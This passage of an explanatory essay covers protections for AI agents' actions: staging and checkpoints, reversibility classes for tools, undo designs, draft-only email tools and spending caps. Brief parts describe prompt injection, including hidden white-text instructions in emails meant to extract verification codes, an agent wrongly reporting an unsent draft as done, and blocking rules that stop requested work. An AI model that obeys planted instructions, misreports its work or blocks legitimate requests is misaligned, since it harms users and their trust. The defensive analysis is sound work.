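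Holding changes also delays people who meant what they asked for. If a shop owner has an agent correct a price list in a shared folder, her colleagues still see the old prices until she commits the change. The agent sees the new prices, so it may report that the job is done. If she asks it to delete old videos to free up a full disk, the disk stays full until she commits the deletion. Zhong and colleagues did not measure these effects, but they follow from the design. Accepting the changes takes one command, so the delay can be short, but it may be very long for someone who doesn't know about the command.

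Programmers who use Git, the standard tool for recording the history of a project's files, already have some of this protection. But Git can restore earlier versions only of files it has been told to track, and projects commonly exclude their largest files and those containing passwords. It also keeps the history in an ordinary folder that an agent can damage.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports a case from September 2026 in which an agent rebuilding a test environment came across junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. It treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted about 48,000 files in under two minutes. It also damaged the Git repository so badly that the file history was unrecoverable. Programmers on Reddit blamed the owner for having no copy on another machine. They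 had a point, but a protection against agents is most useful to people who have not taken precautions of their own.

### Checkpoints in current coding agents

Several coding agents have a lighter protection, the *checkpoint*. The agent changes the real files immediately, and the harness keeps the earlier versions so the user can restore them. This is better than staging for a user who meant her request, because the changes don't wait for her approval. However, checkpoints leave a lot out.

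Claude Code makes a checkpoint before each of the user's prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the checkpoint covers changes made with the product's file-editing tools but not those made by shell commands. This is a large gap for deletion, because the agent has to delete files through the shell. Zhong and colleagues listed the built-in file tools of six harnesses and found none for deleting files in Claude Code. The checkpoint therefore protects well against a bad edit, but a file that the agent removes with `rm` may be lost permanently.

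Rewinding also usually does not undo edits by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for parts of a job. It skips files that are links to other files, but warns the user that it has skipped some. Claude Code keeps file versions for the latest 100 checkpoints in a session, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git as well.

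Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's software kit can also use checkpoints, but they have to turn them on. Anthropic notes in the kit's guide that a rewind can undo a shell command's changes to a file only if one of the editing tools had already modified that file in the main conversation. If a shell command changes a file that the agent never edited, such as an old photograph or a contract, a rewind can't restore it.

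CodeBuddy Code's checkpoints also miss changes made by shell commands, according to CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)*. In the command-line version of Amazon's Kiro, checkpoints last only for the current session and leave out files outside the working folder. Kiro's guide advises users to turn them on for complex work. Because users have to turn them on, these checkpoints are not a protective default, and they help least the people who don't expect trouble.

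A checkpoint of the whole disk would close most of these gaps. Some filesystems can make one, but restoring it may also discard changes the user made in the meantime. YoloFS avoids this by recording the agent's changes separately from everyone else's.

### Why not turn `rm` into a trash command?

A much simpler approach is to make `rm` move files to the trash. On Linux and macOS, a user can do this with an *alias*, a command name that stands for another command. The developer of an agent tool could set up the same alias without mentioning it. *trash-cli*, a small JavaScript program, comes with a recommendation to set up this alias.

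A Python program of the same name, *trash-cli*, comes with the opposite advice. Its page on PyPI, the main index of Python software, says of aliasing `rm` to the trash command, "You can but you shouldn't", though its author once thought the alias was a good idea. The two commands look interchangeable, but `rm` refuses to delete a folder unless the user adds the `-R` option, whereas the trash command moves the folder to the trash without it. The alias makes deleted files recoverable, but it also lets through a mistake that `rm` would have stopped.

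An agent could also be misled if the tool moves deleted files to a trash folder on the same disk. Suppose the agent needs disk space to finish a job and runs `rm` on some old files. The command succeeds, but the disk is as full as before, so the agent may look for more files to delete. If it deletes a confidential file, it may also wrongly report that the file no longer exists.

Programmers argued about this kind of protection decades before AI agents existed, and worried mainly about its effect on users' habits. Clare (1988), in *fixing rm*, quotes another programmer, John Mackin, who thought a safer `rm` was fine as long as its users never worked on any other system, where they would expect the same protection and get into trouble.

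Kamens (1991), in *unix undelete ?????*, admitted to having such an alias himself. He was used to deleting all the files belonging to a paper and then undeleting the one he needed, a habit that would destroy the paper on a machine without the alias. He thought he could remember which machine he was on, but he called it a "REALLY bad idea" to set up the alias for everyone at a university, because many students would not realise that their `rm` was unusual until their first job. Even so, he left open whether the benefit of recoverable files might outweigh the danger.

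The alias can go wrong on a single machine as well.

Chen (1990), in *Protection from "rm"*, describes people who relied on an alias that made `rm` ask before deleting, and then ran `rm` from inside another program, where the alias was not active. This had happened to a friend of his the week before. According to the Python program's documentation, the Bash shell applies aliases only when a person is typing the commands. An agent's harness may run commands in some other way, in which case the alias applies to the user's `rm` commands but not the agent's.

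Users can carry habits from one computer to the next, as Kamens's students would, although models don't. Someone who has twice recovered files after an agent's clean-up may be relaxed about asking for another on a server where `rm` is permanent.

One way round this is to give the safe command its own name. As wrsomsky explains in *Aliasing "rm -i" Considered Harmful*, if `del` moves files to the trash, a user who types it on a machine that doesn't have it gets an error and loses nothing. The Python program's author suggests a variation in which `rm` prints a reminder and fails. This suits agents well, because the model can read the message, use the trash command instead and report correctly what it did. It doesn't stop an agent that looks for another way to delete the file.

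Another option is to let `rm` delete files as usual and block only disastrous deletions. The developer of safe-rm, a wrapper around the command, explains in Launchpad's *Option to move files to `~/.local/share/Trash/`* that he wanted something that could be on every machine by default and otherwise "never get in the way". He considered moving files to a trash can a valid but different purpose. This narrow protection rarely interferes with intended deletions, but it wouldn't save an ordinary file that the agent should have kept.

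Staging avoids more of these objections than the alias does. Inside the session, `rm` still refuses a folder without `-R`, and the agent no longer sees a file after deleting it. Kamens feared that users would mistake the alias's behaviour for the normal behaviour of a computer. They are unlikely to make that mistake with staging, because their files don't change until they accept the agent's work.

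## Which agent actions can be undone

A trash bin and a staging layer both protect a file by keeping its old version, but a saved copy cannot reverse a refund that has reached a customer's bank account. A developer choosing a protection therefore needs to know what it would take to reverse each action.

### Five recovery classes

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools from 20 MCP servers into five classes by what it would take to recover from a call that worked as requested.

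| Class | What recovery takes | Example from the study | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Reading rows from a database | 333 (62.1%) |
| Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Saving a version of a project in Git (a *commit*) | 31 (5.8%) |
| Compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, with an acceptable result | Creating a database table, which the user can delete again | 18 (3.4%) |
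| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Clearing the changes selected for the next Git commit | 39 (7.3%) |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | Changing rows in a database | 115 (21.5%) |

"Hard to recover" also includes changes to passwords and access rights. Any tool missing from the registry counts as irreversible. Under the suggested policy, an agent makes restorable changes without asking and then tells the user. It asks before taking compensable actions unless they fit a budget approved in advance. It always asks before taking actions that are hard to recover from, and it never takes an irreversible action on its own.

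Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that change something, 115 are irreversible, so a developer who wanted to ask only about irreversible calls would still be asking about more than half of them. (These are shares of tools. Agents may use some tools constantly and others never.)

The labels are drafts, which the authors wrote and audited with AI assistance. The only reviewer, a coauthor named Sufi, rated 148 tools, 139 of them by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Even so, only 75 of the ratings matched the registry. Sufi put 67 tools in a more severe class and six in a milder one. Disagreement was greatest in the restorable class, where Sufi left one of the 31 tools and moved the other 30 to more severe classes. Some of the disagreement was about who might see a change and who could repair it. The percentages are therefore rough and may well overstate how much an agent can safely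 do without asking.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi say exact restoration is possible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the actor can already write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

Suppose an agent changes a price in a private spreadsheet. If the harness saved the file first and the agent can write to the folder, the agent can undo the edit by restoring the saved copy. If a customer has already ordered at the wrong price, the agent can restore the file just as easily, but that does not undo the order.

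A *refund* to the wrong customer is harder to undo. The firm can see exactly what happened in its books, but it can't take the money back from the customer's account on its own, and the customer may have spent it. A refund can also remedy a mistaken charge by an agent. This is compensation rather than restoration, because the customer gets the same amount back but may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a refund function doesn't prove that the consequences are limited.

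An agent can delete a *public post* in seconds and still has the text, but people may have read it. The registry classifies every intended delivery to outsiders, including a sent email, as irreversible, even when the service can delete the message.

A notification that merely accompanies a change doesn't affect how an action is classified. If moving a meeting also alerted the guests, the class would depend only on whether the agent could move the meeting back. The guests might disagree with that classification, and the authors acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

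A developer can make some actions restorable by saving the earlier state before each call. If the save fails, the action keeps its original classification. A trash bin does much the same for deletions. The earlier state has to be saved before anyone knows that the action was a mistake, which is a strong argument for building such protections in.

### When a colleague has edited the file since

Suppose a harness saves a copy of a shared document at 10:00, and an agent then enters a wrong price. At 11:00, a colleague rewrites the delivery terms. At noon, the owner notices the price and clicks "undo". If the harness restores the 10:00 copy, it corrects the price but also erases the colleague's new terms. A test that only compared the document with the saved copy would count this as a perfect recovery, because the two are identical.

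Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit on four variants of a text file. The results were the same for all four.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | File left as it is | Agent's edit removed, colleague's kept |
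| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's edit lost | File left as it is | File left as it is |

A *three-way merge* compares the file before the agent's edit, the file just after it, and the file as it is now. The first two versions show what the agent changed, and the last two show what a colleague changed afterward, so the program can remove the agent's changes and keep the colleague's. If both changed the same line, the program stops and lets a person decide. The experiment only tested edits made one after another, not a colleague saving the file during the undo.

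Trash bins largely avoid this problem, so undoing a deletion needs less care than undoing an edit. People don't normally edit a file while it is in the bin, and restoring it overwrites nothing unless someone has since created another file with the same name.

Undoing an action can break later work that depends on it, even if nobody has since edited the files it changed. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, gives the example of an agent that installs a software package, followed by a command that installs a second package that needs it. Undoing only the first installation breaks the second. A version number on each file would reveal edits, but to find a dependency like this the system would have to track which files each program reads.

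### Git, databases and unsaved drafts

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six unmodified MCP tools through 16 situations, using two different texts in each. A complete rerun gave the same results.

Undoing an agent's ordinary Git commit worked. When the commit had completed a merge of two versions of a project, the undo restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. When a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, stepping back one commit removed the colleague's commit from the current history instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file was still on the disk.

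Deleting a database table that the agent had created usually restored the database to its earlier state. If somebody had added a row to the table in the meantime, deleting the table also deleted that row, and the database again looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

The tool for changing existing rows was classed as irreversible. Its changes were final by the time it returned, so the database's `ROLLBACK` command couldn't reverse them. But when the researchers saved the old values first, they could restore them unless the row had changed again, in which case the newer value stayed.

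The browser experiment tested what happens to an unsaved draft when an agent closes the tab. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers. Text in a plain box survived in all three if the page had saved a local copy after every change. The researchers did not operate all the browsers the same way, which may explain some of the differences. Still, no single reversibility class for "close tab" can be right for every page, and the agent's tool may not be able to detect whether a page saves drafts.

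The researchers chose these situations to test specific claims about recovery, so the results are weak evidence of how often an undo fails in ordinary use.

### What MCP's hints leave out

The read-only and destructive labels that an MCP server can give a tool belong to a set of four yes-or-no *hints*. If one is missing, the harness should assume the cautious answer:

- *Read-only*: the tool changes nothing. Assumed false.
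- *Destructive*: the tool may delete or overwrite things, and doesn't just add to them. Assumed true.
- *Idempotent*: repeating the same call has no further effect. Assumed false.
- *Open-world*: the tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does. Assumed true.

Waghmare and Sufi used the November 2025 version of MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to the hints in the July 2026 version. The code definitions in the project's *v2026_07_28*, generated from that version, contain the same four hints and assumed values.

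None of the hints indicates whether an action can be undone. A tool that moves files to the trash and one that deletes them permanently may both be marked destructive. A tool that posts to a company's internal chat could accurately be marked non-destructive, because it only adds a message, and closed-world, because the chat is internal. Yet a colleague may read the message within seconds. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Dumbris, 2026) reports a proposal for a "reversibleHint" that would distinguish moving files to the trash from deleting them permanently. The July 2026 version doesn't include it.

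Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into recovery classes to compare them with their registry. They classed read-only tools as having no effect and all other open-world tools as irreversible. They classed the remaining closed-world tools as hard to recover from if destructive and restorable otherwise, so the chat tool would count as restorable. No combination of hints yields "compensable", so a booking that the user could cancel for a small fee is always misclassified.

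The researchers could compare 481 tools. The hints and the registry disagreed on 118 of them, with the hints more severe for 85 and less severe for 33. If a harness required approval for every tool rated "compensable" or more severe, using the hints instead of the registry would change whether 61 tools needed approval. Of these, 41 would need approval only under the hints. The other 20 would need it only under the registry, including ten that are marked read-only but listed in the registry as irreversible. The registry is a draft, so these disagreements don't prove that the hints are wrong. If the registry is right, relying on the hints would mostly lead to unnecessary approval requests, but would occasionally let through an action that nobody can reverse.

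Some harnesses use even less of this information. According to Dumbris, in March 2026 VS Code's Copilot asked for confirmation before running any tool not marked read-only, so it treated moving something to the trash the same as deleting it permanently.

### Do recovery classes mean fewer interruptions?

If an agent can make restorable changes without asking, it should in theory interrupt its user less often. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. They replayed each run and counted the calls that would have required approval under different policies.

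The simplest policy required confirmation before every write call. The researchers' own *session guard* used the recovery classes. To prevent leaks, once the agent had read any data, the guard also treated every call that could send data out as irreversible unless its destination was on an approved list.

On the 1,209 harmless runs, the guard produced 1,904 approval requests and the simple policy 1,895, so the guard did not reduce requests. In the 1,112 runs that simulated customer service at an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, the two policies produced the same number. This is probably because the agents rarely did anything restorable. When the researchers assumed that the harness saved private files before adding to them, the harmless runs needed only one fewer request.

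The guard did better against attacks. In 949 other runs, the agent came across instructions planted to misuse it. In 29 of these, the attack succeeded and the researchers could link it to a particular call. The guard would have asked before all 29 calls, and the simple policy before 18. But when the researchers counted fetching a web page as ordinary reading rather than a possible leak, the guard's figure also fell to 18. The replay also can't show whether a user would have refused.

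A stricter policy is to block whatever the agent can't undo. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this. Before the agent makes a change, the program looks for steps that would reverse it. It scores those steps from 0 to 1, based on the weakest one, and blocks the change if the score is below 0.8. The researchers tested the program with six models on simulated customer service in the same three industries. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. Four of the models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, but one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on retail tasks.

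Kang and colleagues describe the retail tasks as dominated by what the user wants, and note that the scores don't measure prevented harm. Some of the blocked calls may have been mistakes. But the drop in scores suggests that a rule against irreversible actions often stops an agent from doing what a customer asked for and meant. Such a rule is a poor default for a shop, where many ordinary requests are hard to undo.

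### Compensation, and services that publish an undo

Database designers have dealt with this problem since the 1980s with *compensating transactions*. They split a long job into steps and pair each step with another that counteracts its effects. If a later step fails, the program runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. RAC keeps a log of every call and first retries the failed call or looks for an alternative. If neither works, it cancels the hotel and the flight. A tool's maker can declare in its MCP definition that `cancelFlight` compensates for `bookFlight`, so the model doesn't have to work this out during a failure.

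If RAC finds no compensating step for a tool, it assumes that the tool had no side effects, which the RAC paper calls a simplification. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier makes the opposite assumption about tools it doesn't recognise. That assumption is better for a protection that runs unnoticed, because a user who reads that the trip has been rolled back may not think to check for an email that the agent also sent.

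Compensating for an action usually leaves some lasting effect, such as a cancellation fee. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue that improving the model cannot remove this effect once the agent has acted, and that developers should instead change the tools, for example by adding ways to cancel or by postponing irreversible steps. The first claim is true almost by definition, since they define compensable actions as those with no exact inverse, but the advice is sound.

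Preparation for an undo has to happen before the action. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that nobody can reconstruct a deleted database from the command that deleted it. Its tools have three parts: one saves what an undo would need, one carries out the action, and one can restore the earlier state. The system marks tools that send external email or make payments as unrecoverable because those actions have no such undo.

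Gyawali and colleagues propose extending this to outside services. Each service would offer an undo routine for each call, where possible, and return an "undo context" with every response. This would state how to undo the call, the deadline and any limits. For example, a cloud provider might reverse an action but keep the payment. If one service relies on another, the earlier deadline would apply to both. If Railway had returned this information, an agent could have told its user that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours, rather than leaving people to learn this from a support forum.

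*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some services can cancel a request, recognise a duplicate and report whether a request went through, while others can do only some of these. After a purchase times out, an agent may not know whether the order went through or whether it can be cancelled.

An undo button for a whole job can therefore lead users to expect more than it can reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) recommends that the interface show beforehand which steps the button would reverse and mark those it can't. For the firm that deleted 212 invoices and emailed 60 clients, the interface would offer to restore the invoices and show that the emails can't be unsent.

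## Email tools that write drafts instead of sending

The firm's 60 emails can't be unsent, so any protection has to act before they go out. In one simple arrangement, the agent writes the message and the user presses "send". Google and Anthropic both began with this for Gmail in 2026 and had moved beyond it by December.

### Gmail access for agents in 2026

Google opened an MCP server for Gmail to developers on 22 April. Google's *Gmail API release notes* give creating drafts and labelling messages as examples of what an agent could do with it. On 1 May, Google (2026) announced a public preview and listed what each server offered. The Google Chat server could send replies. The Gmail server had no tool for sending, although its listed "drafting, searching, and read/write capabilities" might suggest otherwise. DragApp's *Gmail MCP Server*, a guide from a software vendor, defended the omission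 as deliberate restraint because it leaves a human to press send.

Claude's Gmail connector, which links Anthropic's assistant to a mailbox, could also draft emails but not send them. In July, its tools could search mail, open a conversation, list labels and drafts, and create a draft, according to *How to Send and Manage Gmail Emails from Claude* (Dash, 2026).

On 18 August, Anthropic announced on X that Claude could now draft and send a reply, adding, "You control when it needs your approval." The date comes from traeai (2026), which reproduces the post, because Anthropic's *Release notes* have no entry for the change. The feature was for paying customers. According to Anthropic's help text at the time, quoted in Schoon's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, Claude would by default ask before sending, replying to or forwarding each email.

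Anthropic has since added an undated exception to that text. According to its *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude still asks before sending by default "outside Auto mode". In Auto mode, an automated check handles approvals, and Claude can send an email without asking unless the check flags it as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Users who want to approve emails themselves can choose Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

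Google took longer to offer sending to everyone. On 24 November, it made its Workspace MCP servers generally available with "built-in user confirmations" (Google, *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control*, 2026). Two days later, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026) reported that the public Gmail server still couldn't send, reply or forward. Only Google's partners had the tools for these actions. Google's setup guide now lists all three tools for every supported kind of login, without mentioning partners.

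The draft-only versions lacked a tool for sending email, which is different from having a protective default. Still, when a user asked for an email and the agent saved a draft, the user got something other than what they had asked for. Claude asking the user for approval is a true protective default.

When an agent calls a sensitive tool, such as the one for sending, Google's server can also reply with a request for approval, which the harness shows to the user. Some harnesses can't display such a request, so Google provides a second address for them with only the tools and results that work without one under its default policy. Unattended programs can run only actions that need no approval, so an agent working overnight could presumably write the firm's 60 emails but not send them.

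It isn't clear how this interacts with Claude's Auto mode. Anthropic's directory labelled the Gmail connector "Made by Google", according to Powerdrill (2026), so an email that passes Anthropic's check might still trigger a prompt from Google. Google's guide says only that its prompts depend on user and administrator policies.

Deletion has stayed more restricted than sending. Anthropic's *Gmail* lists two tools for moving mail to the trash, and the only tool whose name begins with "delete" removes labels. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* confirms that Claude can trash or archive an email but can't delete it permanently. Google's own list also has no tool for permanently deleting mail, and it includes tools for restoring messages from the trash. The older Gmail API does allow permanent deletion, though Google advises developers to prefer the trash. An agent that deletes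 labels could still ruin years of filing, even though the messages themselves would remain.

### Why a draft suits email

Engadget points out that when Claude writes and sends an email in one step, the recipient may well find a mistake before the user does. A draft gives the user a chance to find and correct the mistake before the email is sent.

When a tool drafts a single email instead of sending it, the user has little extra work to do. The draft appears in the mailbox where she would have written the message anyway, and she can send it with a click. If a date is wrong, she can correct it on the spot. With an approval prompt that offers only yes or no, she would have to go back to the agent and explain the problem.

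Drafts also help against emails written to trick the agent. Engadget describes messages with hidden instructions, for instance in white text on a white background, which Claude can read although the user can't see them. An attacker might use them to obtain verification codes for the user's other accounts. If the agent has only a draft tool, it may still write the attacker a message containing the codes, but the message stays in the drafts folder until somebody sends it. (This holds only as long as the agent has no other way to send. Google's login screen mentions permission to send email, so a different program with the same permission might be able to.)

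In a March 2026 interview, Blake Barnes, Google's head of product for Gmail, described drafting as an early stage. He expected Gmail to move from suggested replies, which users can choose to send, to actions that users approve, and eventually to an optional autopilot (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI*). Claude's connector has quickly gone through much the same stages.

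Barnes also divided users into three groups: enthusiasts willing to take risks, cautious people who want to learn more first, and everyday users who don't want to configure anything. Enthusiasts will find the setting that lets an agent send email without asking. Everyday users will probably keep whatever the developer chose, so the default should be chosen mainly for them.

### A tool that cannot send

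Dash called Claude's draft-only connector "practically useless" and asked what the point was of a Gmail tool that could not send or delete emails. His article advertises a rival connector from Composio, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But the complaint is fair for a user who really did want the emails sent. If the firm's owner has to send 60 drafts one by one, the work is tedious, and clients at the bottom of the list may hear about the new prices a day late.

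People frustrated by a protection that blocks a common, legitimate request may switch to a product with weaker protections, or turn the protection off, as the Cursor user did. The rival product, for example, offers more than 61 tools, seven of which delete emails, drafts or conversations. Users have to turn on a feature in the settings to control which tools an agent gets. A new connection includes all the tools unless the user deselects some, so someone who only wanted to send email could end up with an agent that can also delete it.

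Smith found another drawback in Google's public server, which let an agent create a draft but not change it. If the user asked for a friendlier tone, the agent had to write a second draft and leave the first in the folder. The user could then confuse the two and send the wrong one, which is the kind of mistake the safeguard was meant to prevent. Google's current list of tools includes one for updating drafts, which removes the problem for agents that use it.

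The restriction also applied unequally, since independent developers' agents could only leave drafts while Claude could already send email through its own connector. From 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require AI agents to use its MCP servers, so developers who go back to the older API will be breaking the rules. Smith notes that Google hadn't explained who qualified as a partner. Google may have trusted partners to ask for approval properly, but without published criteria, outsiders couldn't tell how much of the restriction was about safety and how much was about business.

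When Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 gained tools for drafting and sending email on 7 July, they stayed off until an administrator had consented to the new permissions and enabled them for the organisation. This leaves the decision to someone who knows what the organisation needs, but an employee whose administrator never enables the tools has the same complaint as Dash.

### The email that nobody sent

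Suppose a user tells her agent, "Email Ariel that I approve the marketing plan," and leaves for the weekend. The agent has only a draft tool, so it saves a draft and reports that the email is done. She gets no bounce or error message, so she has no reason to check her drafts folder. She may learn that the email wasn't sent only when Ariel asks why she never replied.

An unnoticed draft stays unsent indefinitely, while a delayed email goes out unless someone stops it. This makes drafts safer for an angry letter, but riskier for a notice to cancel a contract by midnight, because the user could miss the deadline.

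According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, its `create_draft` tool "returns only the unique ID" of the draft to the agent. The response format also has fields for details such as the subject, recipients, text and date, but none for whether the message has been sent. The agent's main evidence that the message is still a draft is the tool's name.

That should be enough for a competent model in the same conversation, since it chose the tool itself. But a later agent may see only a log entry such as "email to Ariel: successful". With almost no effort, the developer could add a line to the result such as "saved as a draft, not sent", which would be kept in the record.

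According to Google's reference, creating drafts with attachments "is not supported yet", but the tool's inputs include a field for them. The result has no field showing whether a file is attached, so an agent asked to send a contract could write "please find the contract attached" and be unable to tell from the result that the file is missing.

A good report to the user would be something like, "I've written the email to Ariel, but I haven't sent it. It's in your Gmail drafts, ready for you to check and send." She then knows what has been done and what she still has to do. If the email is urgent and the agent knows it can't send, it should warn her before it starts, while she is still at her desk. It should also enter "drafted" in the customer database instead of "notified". If it is later unsure whether the email was sent, it can check whether the message is still in the drafts.

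The developers' own rules for their models require this kind of openness. OpenAI's *Model Spec* treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. It also asks a model that can't fully help with a task to make clear where it falls short. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, lists honesty about what one did and didn't do among the standards of a good professional. It also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements. An agent that said "I've taken care of the email to Ariel" when the email was still a draft would break that rule, even if it had done all that its tools allowed.

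These rules govern what the model tells the user. They don't require outside developers to write clear tool results, and they don't ensure that the user reads the agent's reply. A user who has closed her laptop will miss even an honest message. While she is present, an approval question is harder to miss than a draft because the task visibly stops until she answers. If the agent works while she sleeps, drafts are more practical, provided she expects to find them in the morning.

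### Do people catch errors in drafts?

A draft prevents a mistake only if the person who sends it notices the mistake. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, where doctors have used AI to draft replies to patients' messages.

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) had 20 primary care physicians answer patients' messages in a simulation, with AI drafts to start from. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors were qualified to spot the errors and could correct each one before sending. They missed about two-thirds of them on average, and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

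Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts are too few for a precise estimate. The doctors may also have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting for the answers. But taking part in a study tends to make people more careful, so it isn't obvious which way the simulation was biased.

Results from working clinics give only limited evidence that people check AI drafts before sending them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published between 2023 and 2025. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and almost always needed to edit them before sending. These edits don't prove that clinicians checked the facts. The drafts tended to be longer than clinicians' own replies, so some edits may only have shortened them. Because clinicians used so few drafts, they may also have picked the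 easy or obviously good ones, while an agent's user gets a draft of every message she asked it to send.

How well a draft is written tells a reviewer little about whether it is safe to send. One experiment in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* compared ten replies from GPT-3.5 with ten from doctors. The AI's replies scored higher for empathy and readability, and there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy. In another experiment, GPT-4 drafted answers to messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, which parents and other proxies sometimes use on the patient's behalf. It correctly identified the proxy 76% of the time. A doctor who checked only the medical advice could miss that the reply was addressed to the wrong person. Unrequested disclosures of confidential information were rare, at under 1% of cases, but similar mistakes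 matter in ordinary email, where a well-written message can go to the wrong client.

Careful review can work. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper also explains why some errors survive. Omissions are hard to find because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. The missing contract is an error of this kind, as is a price-change email that leaves out the date the new prices start.

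Review also takes time. In a simulation in the same work, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note. At that rate, the owner would need four and a half hours for her 60 emails. Emails are usually shorter than clinical notes, but even at 30 seconds each, she would need half an hour, and she is unlikely to read the fortieth near-identical message as closely as the first. If the emails differ only in the client's name, showing her one full message, the list of recipients and any text that varies would be more useful.

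It is unclear how far the medical findings apply to an agent's user. She knows what she wanted to tell Ariel, so she should notice if the draft rejects the plan instead of approving it. A figure the agent took from an old email is harder to check, because she would have to look it up, as a doctor has to consult a patient's records. Most of the studies also used models now several generations old. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, which lowers the risk in each draft but gives people less reason to keep checking.

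## Caps on trades, doses and agent spending

A draft offers no protection if the user sends it without reading it. A cap can avoid this weakness if it is a *hard limit*, which the user can't override. A *soft limit* warns the user but lets her continue, so it depends on her attention as much as a draft does. Banks and hospitals used both kinds long before AI agents existed, and have recorded failures of both.

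### How a $58 million order became $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order form had one field for the total value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Since one unit was worth about $7,684, the form produced an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 stocks.

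The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) against the firm explains why the trader didn't notice the error. The trader checked only one of the fields that gave the order's value. That field's price feed was down, so the software multiplied 58 million by a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

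A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, 65 were hard limits and the rest were soft. The trader could click "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down.

The hard limits cancelled any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The soft limits were much lower, at $50 million for a single stock, 30% of a stock's average daily trading volume, and $100 million for the whole basket. The basket warning might have helped most, but the price feed was down, so it read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "Wave notional" means the basket's total value. The trader then clicked "OK" on a last confirmation box that did show the value of the remaining orders,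 about $196 billion.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created them by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard limits in the order form stopped them | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused them | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163bn |
| They ran until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

The trading system sold the shares in small portions meant to last all day, which left time to stop the sale. At 09:07 the trader noticed a problem on a risk screen and cancelled the rest of the order three minutes later. In the 14 minutes the order was live, Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares. It lost $48 million, and a broad index of European shares dropped by just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling.

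The hard limits worked as Citigroup had set them, but they applied to each stock separately, so 291 orders of up to $2 billion each could total $196 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, and it stood at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole basket. Citigroup added it eleven days after the incident and cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

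A $4 billion limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, and the mistaken order was still 111 times the limit. A limit this high rarely blocks ordinary trades, and it catches a number typed into the wrong field because such mistakes tend to be enormous. It would miss an extra zero, which would have made the order $580 million, but that order would have triggered the $100 million soft limit, which is a good reason to have both.

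The developer of an agent's payment tool can easily repeat the London mistake. A cap of $500 per refund doesn't stop an agent from issuing 200 refunds of $499 each, which only a cap on the day's total would prevent.

Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and did not review the new figure until after the incident. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

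### What clinicians do with soft limits

Hospitals have much better figures on how often people override a soft limit. A smart infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein, compares the programmed dose with limits in the hospital's *drug library*. A dose above the soft limit sets off an alert that the nurse can dismiss. If the dose is above the hard limit, the nurse has to lower it or stop using the library.

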